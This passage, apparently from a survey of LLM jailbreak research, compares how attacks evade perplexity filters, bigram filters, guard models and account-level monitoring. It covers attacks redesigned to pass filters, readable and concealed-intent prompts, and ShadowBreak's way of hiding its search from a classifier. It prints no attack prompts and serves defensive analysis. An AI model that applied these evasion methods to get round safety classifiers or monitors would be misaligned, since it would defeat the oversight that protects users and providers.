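The number of requests K that an attack can serve depends on how long it keeps working. If an attacker has 50 requests a day and the provider blocks the attack found by the earlier 10,000-call search after a week, the attack will have served 350 requests at about 30 calls each, which is more than the 20-call method uses. If the attack lasts 30 days, the average falls below 8 calls per request. A provider that responds quickly can therefore make a long search not worth running, even if it can't prevent the search from succeeding.

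How much a repair achieves depends on how much it covers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares repairing a single attack with repairing the weakness that a whole family of attacks exploits. Suppose there are N working attacks, and each round of testing turns up one at random, including ones that the provider has already dealt with. If each repair stops only the attack found, repairing them all takes an average of

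N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

rounds. For 100 attacks, that is about 519. If the 100 attacks form ten equal families and each repair covers a family, the same reasoning gives about 29. The calculation assumes a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers keep inventing more.

Providers seem to have blocked many exact prompts but fixed fewer of the underlying weaknesses. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched the widely shared wording. Their adapted versions still broke Grok 4.5 easily. Updates can remove some weaknesses and leave others. Grok 4.5 no longer had the ten biology jailbreaks found on Grok 4.3, but it had a similar or greater number of jailbreaks in the other four domains.

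Published attacks tend to succeed less often on newer models. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *JailMeter* when they re-tested 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. Patching is one possible reason, and better general safety training is another. Some methods also scored far below their originally reported rates because they changed the request so much that the target answered a different question, which a stricter judge counts as a failure.

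Attackers also move on to new prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) simulated this with votes from Jailbreak Chat, a website where users shared prompts, and found that different jailbreaks dominated at different times in 2023. Votes measure popularity, though, and a prompt can become less popular while it still works.

The best records of reuse and repair come from Tensor Trust, a game in which players used instructions to a language model to guard an account, tried to break into other accounts, and could read every attack they received. These attacks were prompt injections, which override the defender's instructions, so they differ from jailbreaks. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 563,349 records from 2023 and 2024. When an attack broke a player's defence, the player used it against someone else within a week in 10.0% of cases, compared with 0.03% for similar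 attacks that were circulating but had never reached that player. About four fifths of the reuse over two weeks happened on the first day.

Repairs also worked against variants of an attack. After a player changed a defence, the success rate of closely related attacks against it fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other players' defences. But a repair protected only that player, and the attack continued to spread. By contrast, a company that hosts its own model can block an attack for all users at once.

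In June 2026, Anthropic responded to a jailbreak of Fable 5 by training a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the training took about two weeks and that the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A rapid response can therefore shorten the time an attack works, but it can also disrupt ordinary users' work, at least until the provider refines it.

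### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

The Fable 5 jailbreak caused a dispute about how serious a jailbreak is if it works on only a few requests. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June as a restricted version of Mythos 5, which is very good at cyberattacks. According to CNAS, officials soon heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut off access for everyone.

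The government said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the finding a potential narrow jailbreak, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that no tester had found a universal one. The company later tested the reported technique on other models. Weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same software vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability, every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

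If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. But the tests come from the company whose product was at stake, and CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested on 26 June. The department lifted the restriction four days later (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets only answers that the safeguards block as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of such behaviours. A narrow jailbreak usually deserves a lower rating because the attacker has to search again for each new task. An attack with several steps may also require a different jailbreak for each step.

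A jailbreak that works on only a few tasks can still be serious, since one sufficiently dangerous answer could do great harm. In a follow-up post, Anthropic proposed a draft scale from 0 to 4, with separate scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort each use takes, and how easily others can obtain it. The last three correspond roughly to K, u and S in the formula for reusable attacks. Assessors can also raise the rating if no patch is likely soon or if a single output is severe enough.

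The first score measures what a jailbreak adds to existing tools, which the formula leaves out because it counts answers regardless of how useful they are. This score can override the others, because a jailbreak that adds nothing rates 0 however widely it works. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw at that time would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

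CNAS proposes similar criteria but adds "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or an extended task the model carries out on its own. It also grades universality by whether an attack works on one prompt, many prompts in one domain or prompts across several domains. An attack that succeeded on 80% of chemical-weapons requests and on nothing else would count as universal under Timm and colleagues' definition but would reach only the middle grade under CNAS's.

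## Stealth within a single prompt: readable text and concealed intent

An attack is useful only until the provider recognises it, so researchers also compare jailbreaks by how "stealthy" their prompts are. Some researchers call a prompt stealthy if it reads like something a person would write, and others if it hides its harmful purpose. A prompt can have either property without the other. A plain request for help with tax fraud is easy to read and obviously harmful, while the same request in a cipher looks like gibberish but contains no harmful words for a filter to find. A typical GCG prompt has neither property, because it is the harmful request in plain words followed by nonsense.

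### Perplexity and the first filters

Researchers usually measure readability with perplexity. For a text x of n tokens, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)).

P is the probability a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, which is usually but not always more natural.

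In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed blocking prompts whose perplexity was too high. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report in *Breaking the Assumptions* that nearly 90% of the GCG strings in the 2023 study had a perplexity above 1,000, and that a threshold near 1,000 worked best. But a threshold alone blocked too many ordinary prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas added a small classifier that took prompt length into account. Such false alarms are hard to avoid because technical documents, multilingual text and specialist jargon can also have high perplexity (*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, 2026).

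Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a short run of nonsense. For example, if 180 tokens of fluent text at a perplexity of 20 are followed by 20 tokens of gibberish at a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 37, far below the threshold. A second filter from 2023, by Jain and colleagues, avoids this by measuring perplexity within short windows of the prompt. The researchers tried to redesign token-level attacks to get past their filter but had little success, even against Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training. The filter later turned out to be weaker than this result suggested.

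### A filter built from word pairs

Both of these filters need a language model to compute the perplexity, and a different model gives a different number. Boreiko and colleagues wanted a measure that would be the same for every target, so they built theirs by counting. They took about a trillion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, Reddit posts, scientific papers and code, and counted how often each token followed each other token. A pair of neighbouring tokens is called a bigram, and a run of N tokens an N-gram. The probability of token b after token a is

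P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a),

where C is the number of times the pair or the single token occurs. They add 1 to the count of every pair, so that pairs missing from Dolma don't get a probability of zero.

The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven bigrams, with probabilities P₁ to P₇, and its perplexity is

PPL = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7).

Suppose a window contains seven bigrams, each with a probability of 1/100. Its perplexity is the seventh root of the product of the inverse probabilities, 100⁷, which is 100. Replacing one bigram with another whose probability is one in a billion changes the product to 100⁶ × 10⁹, or 10²¹, and raises the perplexity tenfold to 1,000. A second or third such replacement would each raise it tenfold again.

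Boreiko and colleagues set the perplexity limit at a lenient 38,276, which 99.9% of windows of ordinary text stay below. In the example, a window with two of the rare pairs has a perplexity of 10,000 and passes, while one with three has a perplexity of 100,000 and fails.

The filter also passed 99.9% of the prompts in a separate set of everyday instructions, but these averaged only 30 tokens. A longer prompt has more windows that could fail. If 0.1% of windows fail, a 3,000-token document contains about three failing windows on average. The failures probably cluster in unusual passages, so many long documents would still pass. But the false-alarm rate for people who paste in reports or code is likely well above 0.1%.

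Boreiko and colleagues found that counting longer runs of tokens, up to six, made the filter worse. Even in a very large collection of text, most long runs of ordinary words are rare or absent, so ordinary text began to look as unusual as the attacks. The bigram version also lets anyone look up which pairs raised a prompt's score and where they come from. In successful GCG prompts against Llama-2-7B, for example, an unusually large share of the pairs came from Reddit.

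### Attacks that know about the filter

Boreiko and colleagues tested five attacks on ten open-weight models with 300 HarmBench requests. They ran each attack without the filter, then applied the filter to the same prompts. Finally they redesigned each attack so that its search kept only prompts that the filter would accept. The average success rates were:

| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, redesigned attack |
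|---|---|---|---|
| Random token search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The 1% figure for GCG is the average of the ten models' rates. The paper mistakenly prints their sum, 0.09, as the average.

The filter is very effective against token-level attacks that ignore it (middle column), but most of the protection disappears once the attacker takes the filter into account (last column). The filter doesn't reduce PAIR's success in either case, because PAIR's attacker model writes ordinary sentences.

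Random token search still succeeded far more often than PAIR under the filter, but the table compares attacks with different levels of access. The search used the target's output probabilities and GCG used its gradients, so an attacker who sees only the target's text output could not run either in this form.

The filter's effect also varied between models. It cut the success rate of the redesigned token search from 82% to 63% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 97% to 96% on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. Even before the redesign, the prompts that worked on Llama-3.1-8B consisted of more common word pairs. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that the model's safety training may have included gibberish attacks, which would have left only more natural ones effective.

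### Passing a filter and being readable

The redesigned prompts pass the filter but would not fool a person, because they consist largely of common words in no sensible order. On Llama-2-7B, the redesign lowered the median bigram perplexity of the token-search prompts from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the filter's limit. Llama-2's own perplexity for the same prompts fell much less, from about 784,000 to 56,000.

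Boreiko and colleagues also built a filter from Llama-2's own perplexity, with a limit of 5,000 per window. It would block most prompts redesigned to pass the bigram filter, if the two perplexity measurements are comparable. A provider that ran both filters would therefore stop most of these prompts, at least until the attacker redesigned them to pass both.

That second redesign would probably succeed too, because attackers who prepared for the neural filter beat it as often as they beat the bigram filter. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, token search succeeded 90% of the time without a filter and 62% of the time against either one. The attack needed about seven times as much computation against the neural filter as with no filter, and 1.5 times as much against the bigram filter.

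When Boreiko and colleagues tightened the limit so that only 95% of ordinary windows passed, the token search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. Requiring more natural text therefore made this attack less successful. But a filter that rejects one ordinary window in twenty would block a large share of legitimate prompts, so few providers could use it.

Even the lenient limit blocks many ordinary sentences in some languages other than English. Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into twelve languages and counted how many the filter blocked. The requests were harmful, but they were written in plain words and the filter doesn't assess meaning, so they are a fair test of how it handles ordinary sentences. It blocked 0.3% of them in English, 26% in Spanish, 29% in German, 38% in French and 69% in Finnish. They describe the rates for grammatically simpler languages,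 including Spanish, German and French, as relatively low, but a chatbot that blocked more than a quarter of requests in Spanish would be of little use to Spanish speakers.

The filter blocked none of the Korean or Chinese requests, but their fluency may not be the reason. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026) note in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* that a tokeniser may split a rare character into several pieces, and that the later pieces are easy to predict from the first. This lowers the perplexity per token without making the text more natural. If this happened here, the filter would also let through too much nonsense in those scripts.

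Fluent jailbreaks pass perplexity filters almost by definition. Pratap and colleagues tested 100 jailbreak prompts, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources on six open-weight models. A perplexity filter flagged none of them in 3,000 records. The researchers defined the jailbreaks they studied as fluent text with perplexity in the ordinary range, so this result was largely expected. It does confirm that such prompts are common in public collections and that a provider needs some other way to catch them.

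### Measuring concealed intent

The usual alternative is a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a prompt or reply is harmful. Researchers can also use guard models to measure concealment, since a harmful prompt that a guard model classifies as safe has its purpose hidden at least from that model.

Geng, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, measured both kinds of stealth on the same prompts. They scored readability by perplexity and by the number of errors that a grammar checker found, and concealment by a score from Llama Guard, an open guard model from Meta. A positive score means that the prompt leans towards "safe". The table gives the plain requests, seven of the eight existing methods that they tested and their own method:

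| Prompts | Perplexity | Grammar errors | Llama Guard score (in tenths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 38.9 | 0.04 | −1.60 |
| GCG | 2,877.8 | 5.66 | −1.21 |
| Jailbroken (explicit instructions) | 5.6 | 2.04 | −1.16 |
| AutoDAN (fluent text) | 52.9 | 1.76 | −1.18 |
| ArtPrompt (words drawn in characters) | 4.4 | 48.50 | −0.35 |
| DrAttack (request in fragments) | 18.0 | 11.26 | −0.04 |
| DRA (disguised request) | 14.6 | 78.86 | −0.68 |
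| Cipher (encoded request) | 32.6 | 160.80 | 0.47 |
| Geng and colleagues' method | 53.4 | 1.56 | 0.51 |

None of the existing methods did well on both fluency and concealment. AutoDAN's prompts contain few grammar errors, but Llama Guard scores them almost as badly as GCG's. Cipher is the only existing method in the table with a positive score, but it has by far the most grammar errors. Geng and colleagues conclude that attacks have had to give up either fluency or concealment.

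The table also shows that perplexity can be a poor measure of readability. ArtPrompt has the lowest perplexity, lower even than a plain English sentence, presumably because drawings made of repeated characters are easy to predict. A perplexity filter with a threshold of 1,000 would stop only GCG. The grammar checker flags the drawings and ciphers, but its figures are total error counts, which also rise with prompt length.

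The trade-off is looser than Geng and colleagues' conclusion suggests. DRA has seven times as many grammar errors as DrAttack, yet Llama Guard still rates it as more harmful, so its unnatural text does not conceal its intent any better. Geng and colleagues class only AutoDAN as fluent, although Jailbroken, which they class as having no stealth, has almost as few errors and a much lower perplexity. The claim that fluent attacks fail to hide their intent therefore rests on very few examples.

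Their second measure of concealment is how many successful attacks remain after a guard model has checked both the prompt and the reply. On Gemini 3, the WildGuard classifier stopped all of AutoDAN's successful attacks and half of Cipher's, while two other guards stopped none of Cipher's. But AutoDAN had only three successes in 150 requests (2%), and Cipher had two (1.33%). The results for DrAttack are more informative because it had 59 successes, of which the three guards stopped between 58% and 75%.

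Geng and colleagues' own method averaged 0.80 grammar errors per prompt in the Gemini 3 test, and the three guards stopped between 18% and 26% of its successful attacks. It succeeded on every request to Gemini 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and on 82.7% of requests to GPT-5. None of the other nine sets of prompts, which included the plain requests, succeeded on GPT-5 more than 2.7% of the time. If these figures hold, a prompt can be readable and still conceal its intent, and the trade-off among earlier methods was specific to those methods.

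The GPT-5 result is the least certain. A reply counted as a success only if the judge marked it both harmful and related to the request, but GPT-5's replies averaged only 2.44 for relatedness on a scale from 1 to 5. The judge's yes-or-no verdict was evidently lenient. Geng and colleagues also tried each request five times with this method.

A guard's score measures only how well an attack evades that guard. Providers can train their own guards on attacks they have seen, so evading Llama Guard one year may help little against a different classifier the next. Encodings such as Cipher are also limited because the target model has to understand the hidden request and still agree to answer it. Cipher had no success against GPT-5, consistent with the near-zero success of encodings on other guarded frontier models.

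### Attacks built from shared seeds

A prompt can also give itself away by resembling other attacks. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, studied this in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks whose Llama-2 results came up earlier. Seven of the attacks either are well-known prompts from the Jailbreak Chat website or use human-written jailbreaks like these as "seeds" that a program then varies. Chu and colleagues ran the attacks on up to nine models and measured what was left of their success under eight defences, first one at a time and then together. One of the defences was Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta. The average success rates for some of the attacks were:

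| Attack | Starts from a seed | No added defence | Perplexity filter | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random token search | Yes | 87% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Yes | 58% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | No | 57% | 9% | 12% | 2% |
| TAP | No | 65% | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | No | 64% | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | No | 63% | 63% | 57% | 36% |

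AutoDAN and GCG ran only on the five open-weight models, so their rates are not directly comparable with the others. Comparing the rates within each row shows that Prompt-Guard stopped practically every attack that began from a seed, including the most successful one in the study, but had little effect on PAIR, TAP and DrAttack. Chu and colleagues attribute this difference to how varied the prompts are. Programs that start from the same few seeds produce prompts that resemble each other and differ from what ordinary users write, while PAIR and TAP write a new prompt for each request.

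Chu and colleagues and Boreiko and colleagues both tested the random token search, but their perplexity filters had opposite results. Boreiko and colleagues' bigram filter reduced the original attack's success rate to 0%, while Chu and colleagues' filter left it at 87%. The most likely explanation is the averaging problem from the earlier example. The attack surrounds a short run of odd tokens with a long handwritten template, so an average over the whole prompt mostly reflects fluent text, while an eight-token window can fall entirely on the odd tokens. Chu and colleagues' filter reduced the success of only two attacks, GCG and translation into Zulu, the latter from 30% to 4%. It had no effect on text encoded in Base64, which no person could read.

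Seed-based attacks are easy to filter in their published form. These tests did not include versions redesigned to evade Prompt-Guard, and the bigram filter results show how much a redesign can change. An attacker could also write a new seed unlike the old ones, but it would work only until the provider had seen enough prompts that use it.

The success that remains under all eight defences may also overstate the danger, because the 160 test questions include the mild ones that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. In six of the 16 categories, including political activities and adult content, the plain questions succeeded 78% to 94% of the time. Some of PAIR's remaining 16% success rate probably comes from such questions, because neither the target nor the filters treated them as harmful. Running eight defences at once can also block more ordinary prompts. If each wrongly blocked a different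 1%, together they would block 8%.

### Does readable text cost success?

Early results suggested that an attacker has to give up readability to gain success. GCG's gibberish was much more effective than most readable prompts, and the random changes of repeated sampling also raise the perplexity of a request. *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests this trade-off directly with an attack called LIAR. A small language model without safety training continues the harmful request with a sentence or so of ordinary prose, and the attacker sends the result to the target. If the target refuses, the small model writes another continuation. The attack needs no gradients, probabilities or training, and it doesn't use the target's replies to improve later attempts.

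Beetham and colleagues compared it with three other attacks that add text to a request. One of them, AdvPrompter, spends about 22 hours training a language model to write readable endings. The averages over six open-weight models were:

| Attack | Perplexity of the added text | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94,619 | 86% | not tested |
| AutoDAN | 117 | 81% | not tested |
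| AdvPrompter | 29 | 46% | 87% |
| LIAR | 2 | 33% | 79% |

With one attempt, success falls as the text becomes more natural, exactly as the rule predicts. With 100 attempts, the two most readable attacks come close to GCG's single-attempt success rate or pass it. Comparing 100 attempts with one is less uneven than it seems, because GCG searches for about 15 minutes to produce its one prompt, while LIAR can write 100 continuations in under 15 seconds.

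The average combines very different results across targets. On Falcon-7B and Pythia-7B, which have little resistance to any attack, LIAR succeeded more than 70% of the time on the first attempt. On Llama-2-7B, the hardest of the six and the only one with strict refusal training, LIAR's readable text succeeded on 3.9% of requests with 100 attempts and 9.3% with 1,000, while GCG reached 23.7% with one. But AdvPrompter reached 28.9% on the same model with 100 attempts, and its text had about a thousandth of GCG's perplexity. Readable endings can evidently break Llama-2-7B, but finding them took training that LIAR doesn't use.

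The results on newer models are mixed. With 100 attempts, LIAR's success rate was 96% on Llama-3.3-70B, 59% on GPT-4.1-mini and 37% on GPT-4.1.

These rates are probably too high. Beetham and colleagues counted a reply as a success if its opening contained no phrase from a list of refusals, a method that did poorly in JailbreakBench's comparison of judges. The added text can also change the subject, so that the target answers a milder question than the original, and a search for refusal phrases can't detect this. The added text still matters, because repetition alone can't explain LIAR's results. In a control experiment on Vicuna-7B, sending each plain request 100 times worked for 7% of requests, compared with 97% for LIAR under the same scoring, though some of that gap may come from milder questions.

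LIAR's perplexity covers only the added text, and an average of 2 would make that text more predictable than most human writing, so the order of the attacks is more trustworthy than the values. More importantly, the harmful request stays in the prompt in plain words. LIAR is stealthy only in that its text is readable, and a guard model that checks meaning would have no special difficulty with it.

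*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) also produces readable prompts that still work as jailbreaks. It samples them from a diffusion language model, which writes by gradually turning random noise into text, and finds that their perplexity is similar to that of ordinary chat messages.

Al-Lawati and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, though with a different kind of attack. They searched for prompts that make a model write at enormous length, which wastes the provider's computing power but produces nothing harmful. They kept the search method fixed and changed only how it turned numbers into text. The original version picked each token separately and produced gibberish, while the new one used a diffusion language model. To avoid the problem with rare characters, they measured perplexity per character, which was between 1,000 and 10 million for the original version and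 between 3 and 5 for the new one.

The more natural prompts still triggered outputs of at least 20,000 tokens on nine of ten models. They did so less often than the gibberish on most models, as the rule would predict, but more often on GPT-OSS-20B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of text also changed how the models compared. With gibberish, GPT-5.4 seemed about 40 times as likely as Claude Sonnet 4.6 to produce such long outputs, but with natural text the two were within a factor of 1.6. A provider that tests only with gibberish could therefore badly misjudge its risk from prompts that people might write.

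The new prompts are far closer to ordinary language than the old ones, but they probably still read strangely. If a token averages four characters, their perplexity of 3 to 5 per character corresponds to about 80 to 600 per token, compared with 39 for the plain requests that Geng and colleagues measured.

Readable attacks have matched gibberish on several targets, so readability does not always reduce success. For a fixed attack and target, however, requiring more natural text usually lowers the success rate, and the attacker can make up some or all of the loss with more attempts, a trained attacker model or a better method. Wang and colleagues' scaling study, which compares attacks on both success and stealth, belongs with the comparisons on equal budgets. When an attacker relies on more attempts, as LIAR does, each prompt looks ordinary by itself, but the provider may receive a hundred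 versions of the same harmful request from one account.

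## The trace that many queries leave

An attacker who sends a hundred readable versions of one request leaves a trace that includes the queries themselves, their times, the accounts and network addresses they came from, and any warnings that a safety classifier raised.

Signals too weak to act on in a single query can reveal an attacker across many. Suppose that a classifier gives a raised score to 5% of ordinary queries and 30% of an attacker's. A provider can't block every such query, because it would block one ordinary query in twenty. But if it looks at 20 queries from each account and reacts only to six or more raised scores, it flags 58% of attackers and about 1 in 3,000 ordinary users. These figures assume that a user's queries are independent. A security engineer may ask about software flaws all day, so the real rate of false alarms would be higher.

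### Flagged and unflagged queries

A query is flagged if the provider's classifier marks it as harmful. A flag is different from a refusal, since the target model may refuse a query that the classifier passed, or answer one that the classifier later flags. Most jailbreak studies count all queries alike, even though a flagged query can lead to the attacker losing their account and an unflagged one costs only a fraction of a cent.

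Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, made this argument about image filters, such as those that stop users from posting nudity. The attacker keeps altering a forbidden picture until the filter passes it, and sees only the filter's verdict. They proposed to measure the cost of such an attack as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged.

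Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag. In tests of existing attacks on a standard image classifier, between 50% and 84% of the queries would have counted as flagged.

They then redesigned the attacks to draw fewer flags, though this took more queries overall. Against a commercial nudity detector, one attack originally needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311, with 79 flagged. Facebook's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. On a platform that stopped accounts at that point, the original attack would use up about 25 accounts and the redesigned one about 12. By the formula, the redesign lowers the total cost once a flag adds about as much cost as the query itself.

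Another redesign had a much worse trade-off. It cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged ones to 1.1 million from about 800, so it saves money only if a flag costs more than about 3,300 ordinary queries. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed from Facebook's and Twitter's rules that a flag costs as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries, so the redesign may or may not save money. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises these attacks for treating unflagged queries as free, and proposes attacks that account for both costs.

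The formula also leaves out the pattern that the unflagged queries form. A million nearly identical pictures would stand out to anyone who compared them, even if each one passed the filter.

### Warnings and account closures

AI companies publish the outline of their enforcement rules but not the exact thresholds. OpenAI tells developers that it sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, it returns an error and sends a warning email. If they continue beyond a stated period, usually seven days, it ends the customer's access to the model. According to OpenAI's help pages, individual users may have their accounts temporarily suspended, or permanently closed if the violations continue after a warning.

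Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy among its reasons for banning accounts. For API customers, it ties warnings to account-wide thresholds. Google says that when someone misuses its Gemini models, it disables only that service, and only after a warning, as Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral*.

Thousands of people may send queries through one business customer's account, so a single attacker can endanger everyone's access. OpenAI therefore asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each query, a code that stands for the end user without naming them. OpenAI can then block one user instead of the whole account. It warns developers that they must stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and that it can't currently unblock an identifier.

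### How many queries an account allows

If the provider flags a share f of an attacker's queries and closes the account after k flags, the account lasts for about

k / f

queries. With f = 0.9 and k = 5, that is 5.6, so the attacker gets between five and six queries. If flags arrive independently, the account has an 89% chance of being gone by the sixth query. The table shows other cases.

| Share of queries flagged | Account closes after 1 flag | After 5 flags | After 20 flags |
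|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 queries | 5.6 queries | 22 queries |
| 50% | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 5% | 20 | 100 | 400 |

If a provider closes an attacker's account after six calls, the attack has to succeed within those six, at the start of the ASR-budget curve. Its success rate at 100 or 10,000 calls is a poor guide to how it will do. Attacks can also rank differently at small and large budgets, as TAP and repeated sampling did in He and colleagues' tests.

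Even ASR@5 overstates the success rate of an attacker with one account, because it allows five calls for every request, while the account allows only five or six in total. In the earlier example with ten requests, a budget of 5 calls per request produced five successes in 37 calls. At f = 0.9 and k = 5, those calls would use up about seven accounts. A budget of 100 produced eight successes in 276 calls, which would use up about 50 accounts. The three additional successes would therefore require about 43 more accounts.

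The calculation is only a rough guide. The share of flagged queries usually changes during a search, because an attack that revises its prompts may draw fewer flags over time. Providers may also give more weight to serious violations, let old flags expire, or allow time after a warning, as OpenAI does for its business customers. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that its automated attack cost about $330 but took 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans.

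### Counting only the harmful queries

Mu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring*, applied the distinction between flagged and unflagged queries to language models. For each harmful request, they counted how many queries an attack sent to the target and how many of those Prompt-Guard, Meta's small classifier, labelled as jailbreaks. They used this measure to compare PAIR with their own attack, ShadowBreak, on 50 AdvBench requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo:

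| Attack | All queries per request | Flagged queries per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 140.4 | 27.4 | 84% |
| ShadowBreak | 403 | 3.1 | 92% |

ShadowBreak sent nearly three times as many queries as PAIR but drew about a ninth as many flags. Almost all of its queries were harmless questions, whose answers it used to make a local model behave more like the target. It then searched for jailbreaks on the local model and sent the target only three finished prompts per request. The provider's records would therefore contain the harmless questions and the finished prompts, but not the search.

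PAIR's figures also give a measured value of f, since Prompt-Guard flagged about 20% of its queries. At that rate, an account that closed after five flags would last about 26 queries. PAIR's 27.4 flags per request would use up five or six accounts, while ShadowBreak's 3.1 would use up less than one. A stronger classifier would presumably have flagged more of PAIR's prompts, since Prompt-Guard was also weak against PAIR in Chu and colleagues' tests.

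ShadowBreak hides the search but not the final prompt, as Mu and colleagues acknowledge. The version with 92% success sent three final prompts per request, and Prompt-Guard flagged essentially all of them, so a provider that blocked flagged prompts would have stopped the attack. A second version had 80% success and averaged 1.5 flagged prompts per request.

These results are now dated. Even in 2024, the version that reached 92% on GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 2% on the newer GPT-4o mini. The measure is still useful as long as a study also reports the total number of queries and names the classifier used for flagging.

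### Stateful monitoring of images

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) developed stateful monitoring for image classifiers, which judges each query together with earlier ones. Black-box attacks make a long series of small changes to one picture, so their queries resemble each other far more than a normal user's do. The defence stores each user's recent queries and measures the average distance between a new picture and the most similar stored ones. If that distance is too small, it reports an attack, and the provider can close the account.

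Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to turn each picture into a short list of numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel would not work well, because a slight rotation changes most of the pixels. The lists also take up less storage than the pictures, and the provider doesn't have to keep the users' pictures.

Chen and colleagues measured the defence by how many times it detects an attacker before the attack succeeds, which is also the number of accounts the attacker loses. This measure suits a provider better than a success rate does, because the provider can make each account more expensive by requiring a phone number or a credit card. The defence can't detect an attack prepared entirely on another model, so they suggest combining it with a defence against such attacks.

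They set the threshold so that the defence would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order. At that rate, a service that closed accounts at the first flag would close an honest user's account after about 1,000 pictures on average. They note that a real service may need a lower rate.

A similarity test can mistake a real user's pictures for an attack if they look almost the same, as consecutive frames from a security camera do. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second test. Once the first test has found a group of similar pictures, the second checks how the classifier's confidence scores change from one picture to the next. An attacker chooses each picture based on earlier answers, so the scores depend on what came before, while those of the camera frames should not. Together, the two tests wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless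 sequences and detected all the attacks, compared with 42% and 97% for an earlier method. Even 6% would be far too many for closing accounts automatically.

### Why text is harder

*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why the method doesn't carry over easily to language models. An attacker can reword a text freely, so the defence has to compare meanings instead of surface features. Honest chatbot users often send similar requests, so similarity alone is poor evidence of an attack. Because attackers can use many accounts, the defence has to store everyone's traffic.

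The second reason is a matter of degree, as the security camera shows, but it is much more serious for text because thousands of students may ask for help with the same homework on the same evening. A monitor for text has to find groups of similar queries and then decide whether each group is harmful.

A defence can reduce the problem by tracking only the current conversation. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that scores each turn for harmfulness and raises an alarm when the running total passes a threshold. Nearly nine in ten successful jailbreaks finished without an alarm, while more than one in seven harmless conversations set one off. The jailbreaks relied on personas and role-play in which each turn was polite and so added little to the total.

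### A monitor that groups queries across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that checks activity across accounts. They mainly wanted to catch attackers who split a cyberattack into harmless-looking tasks and give each task to a different account. An ordinary monitor, which checks one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack.

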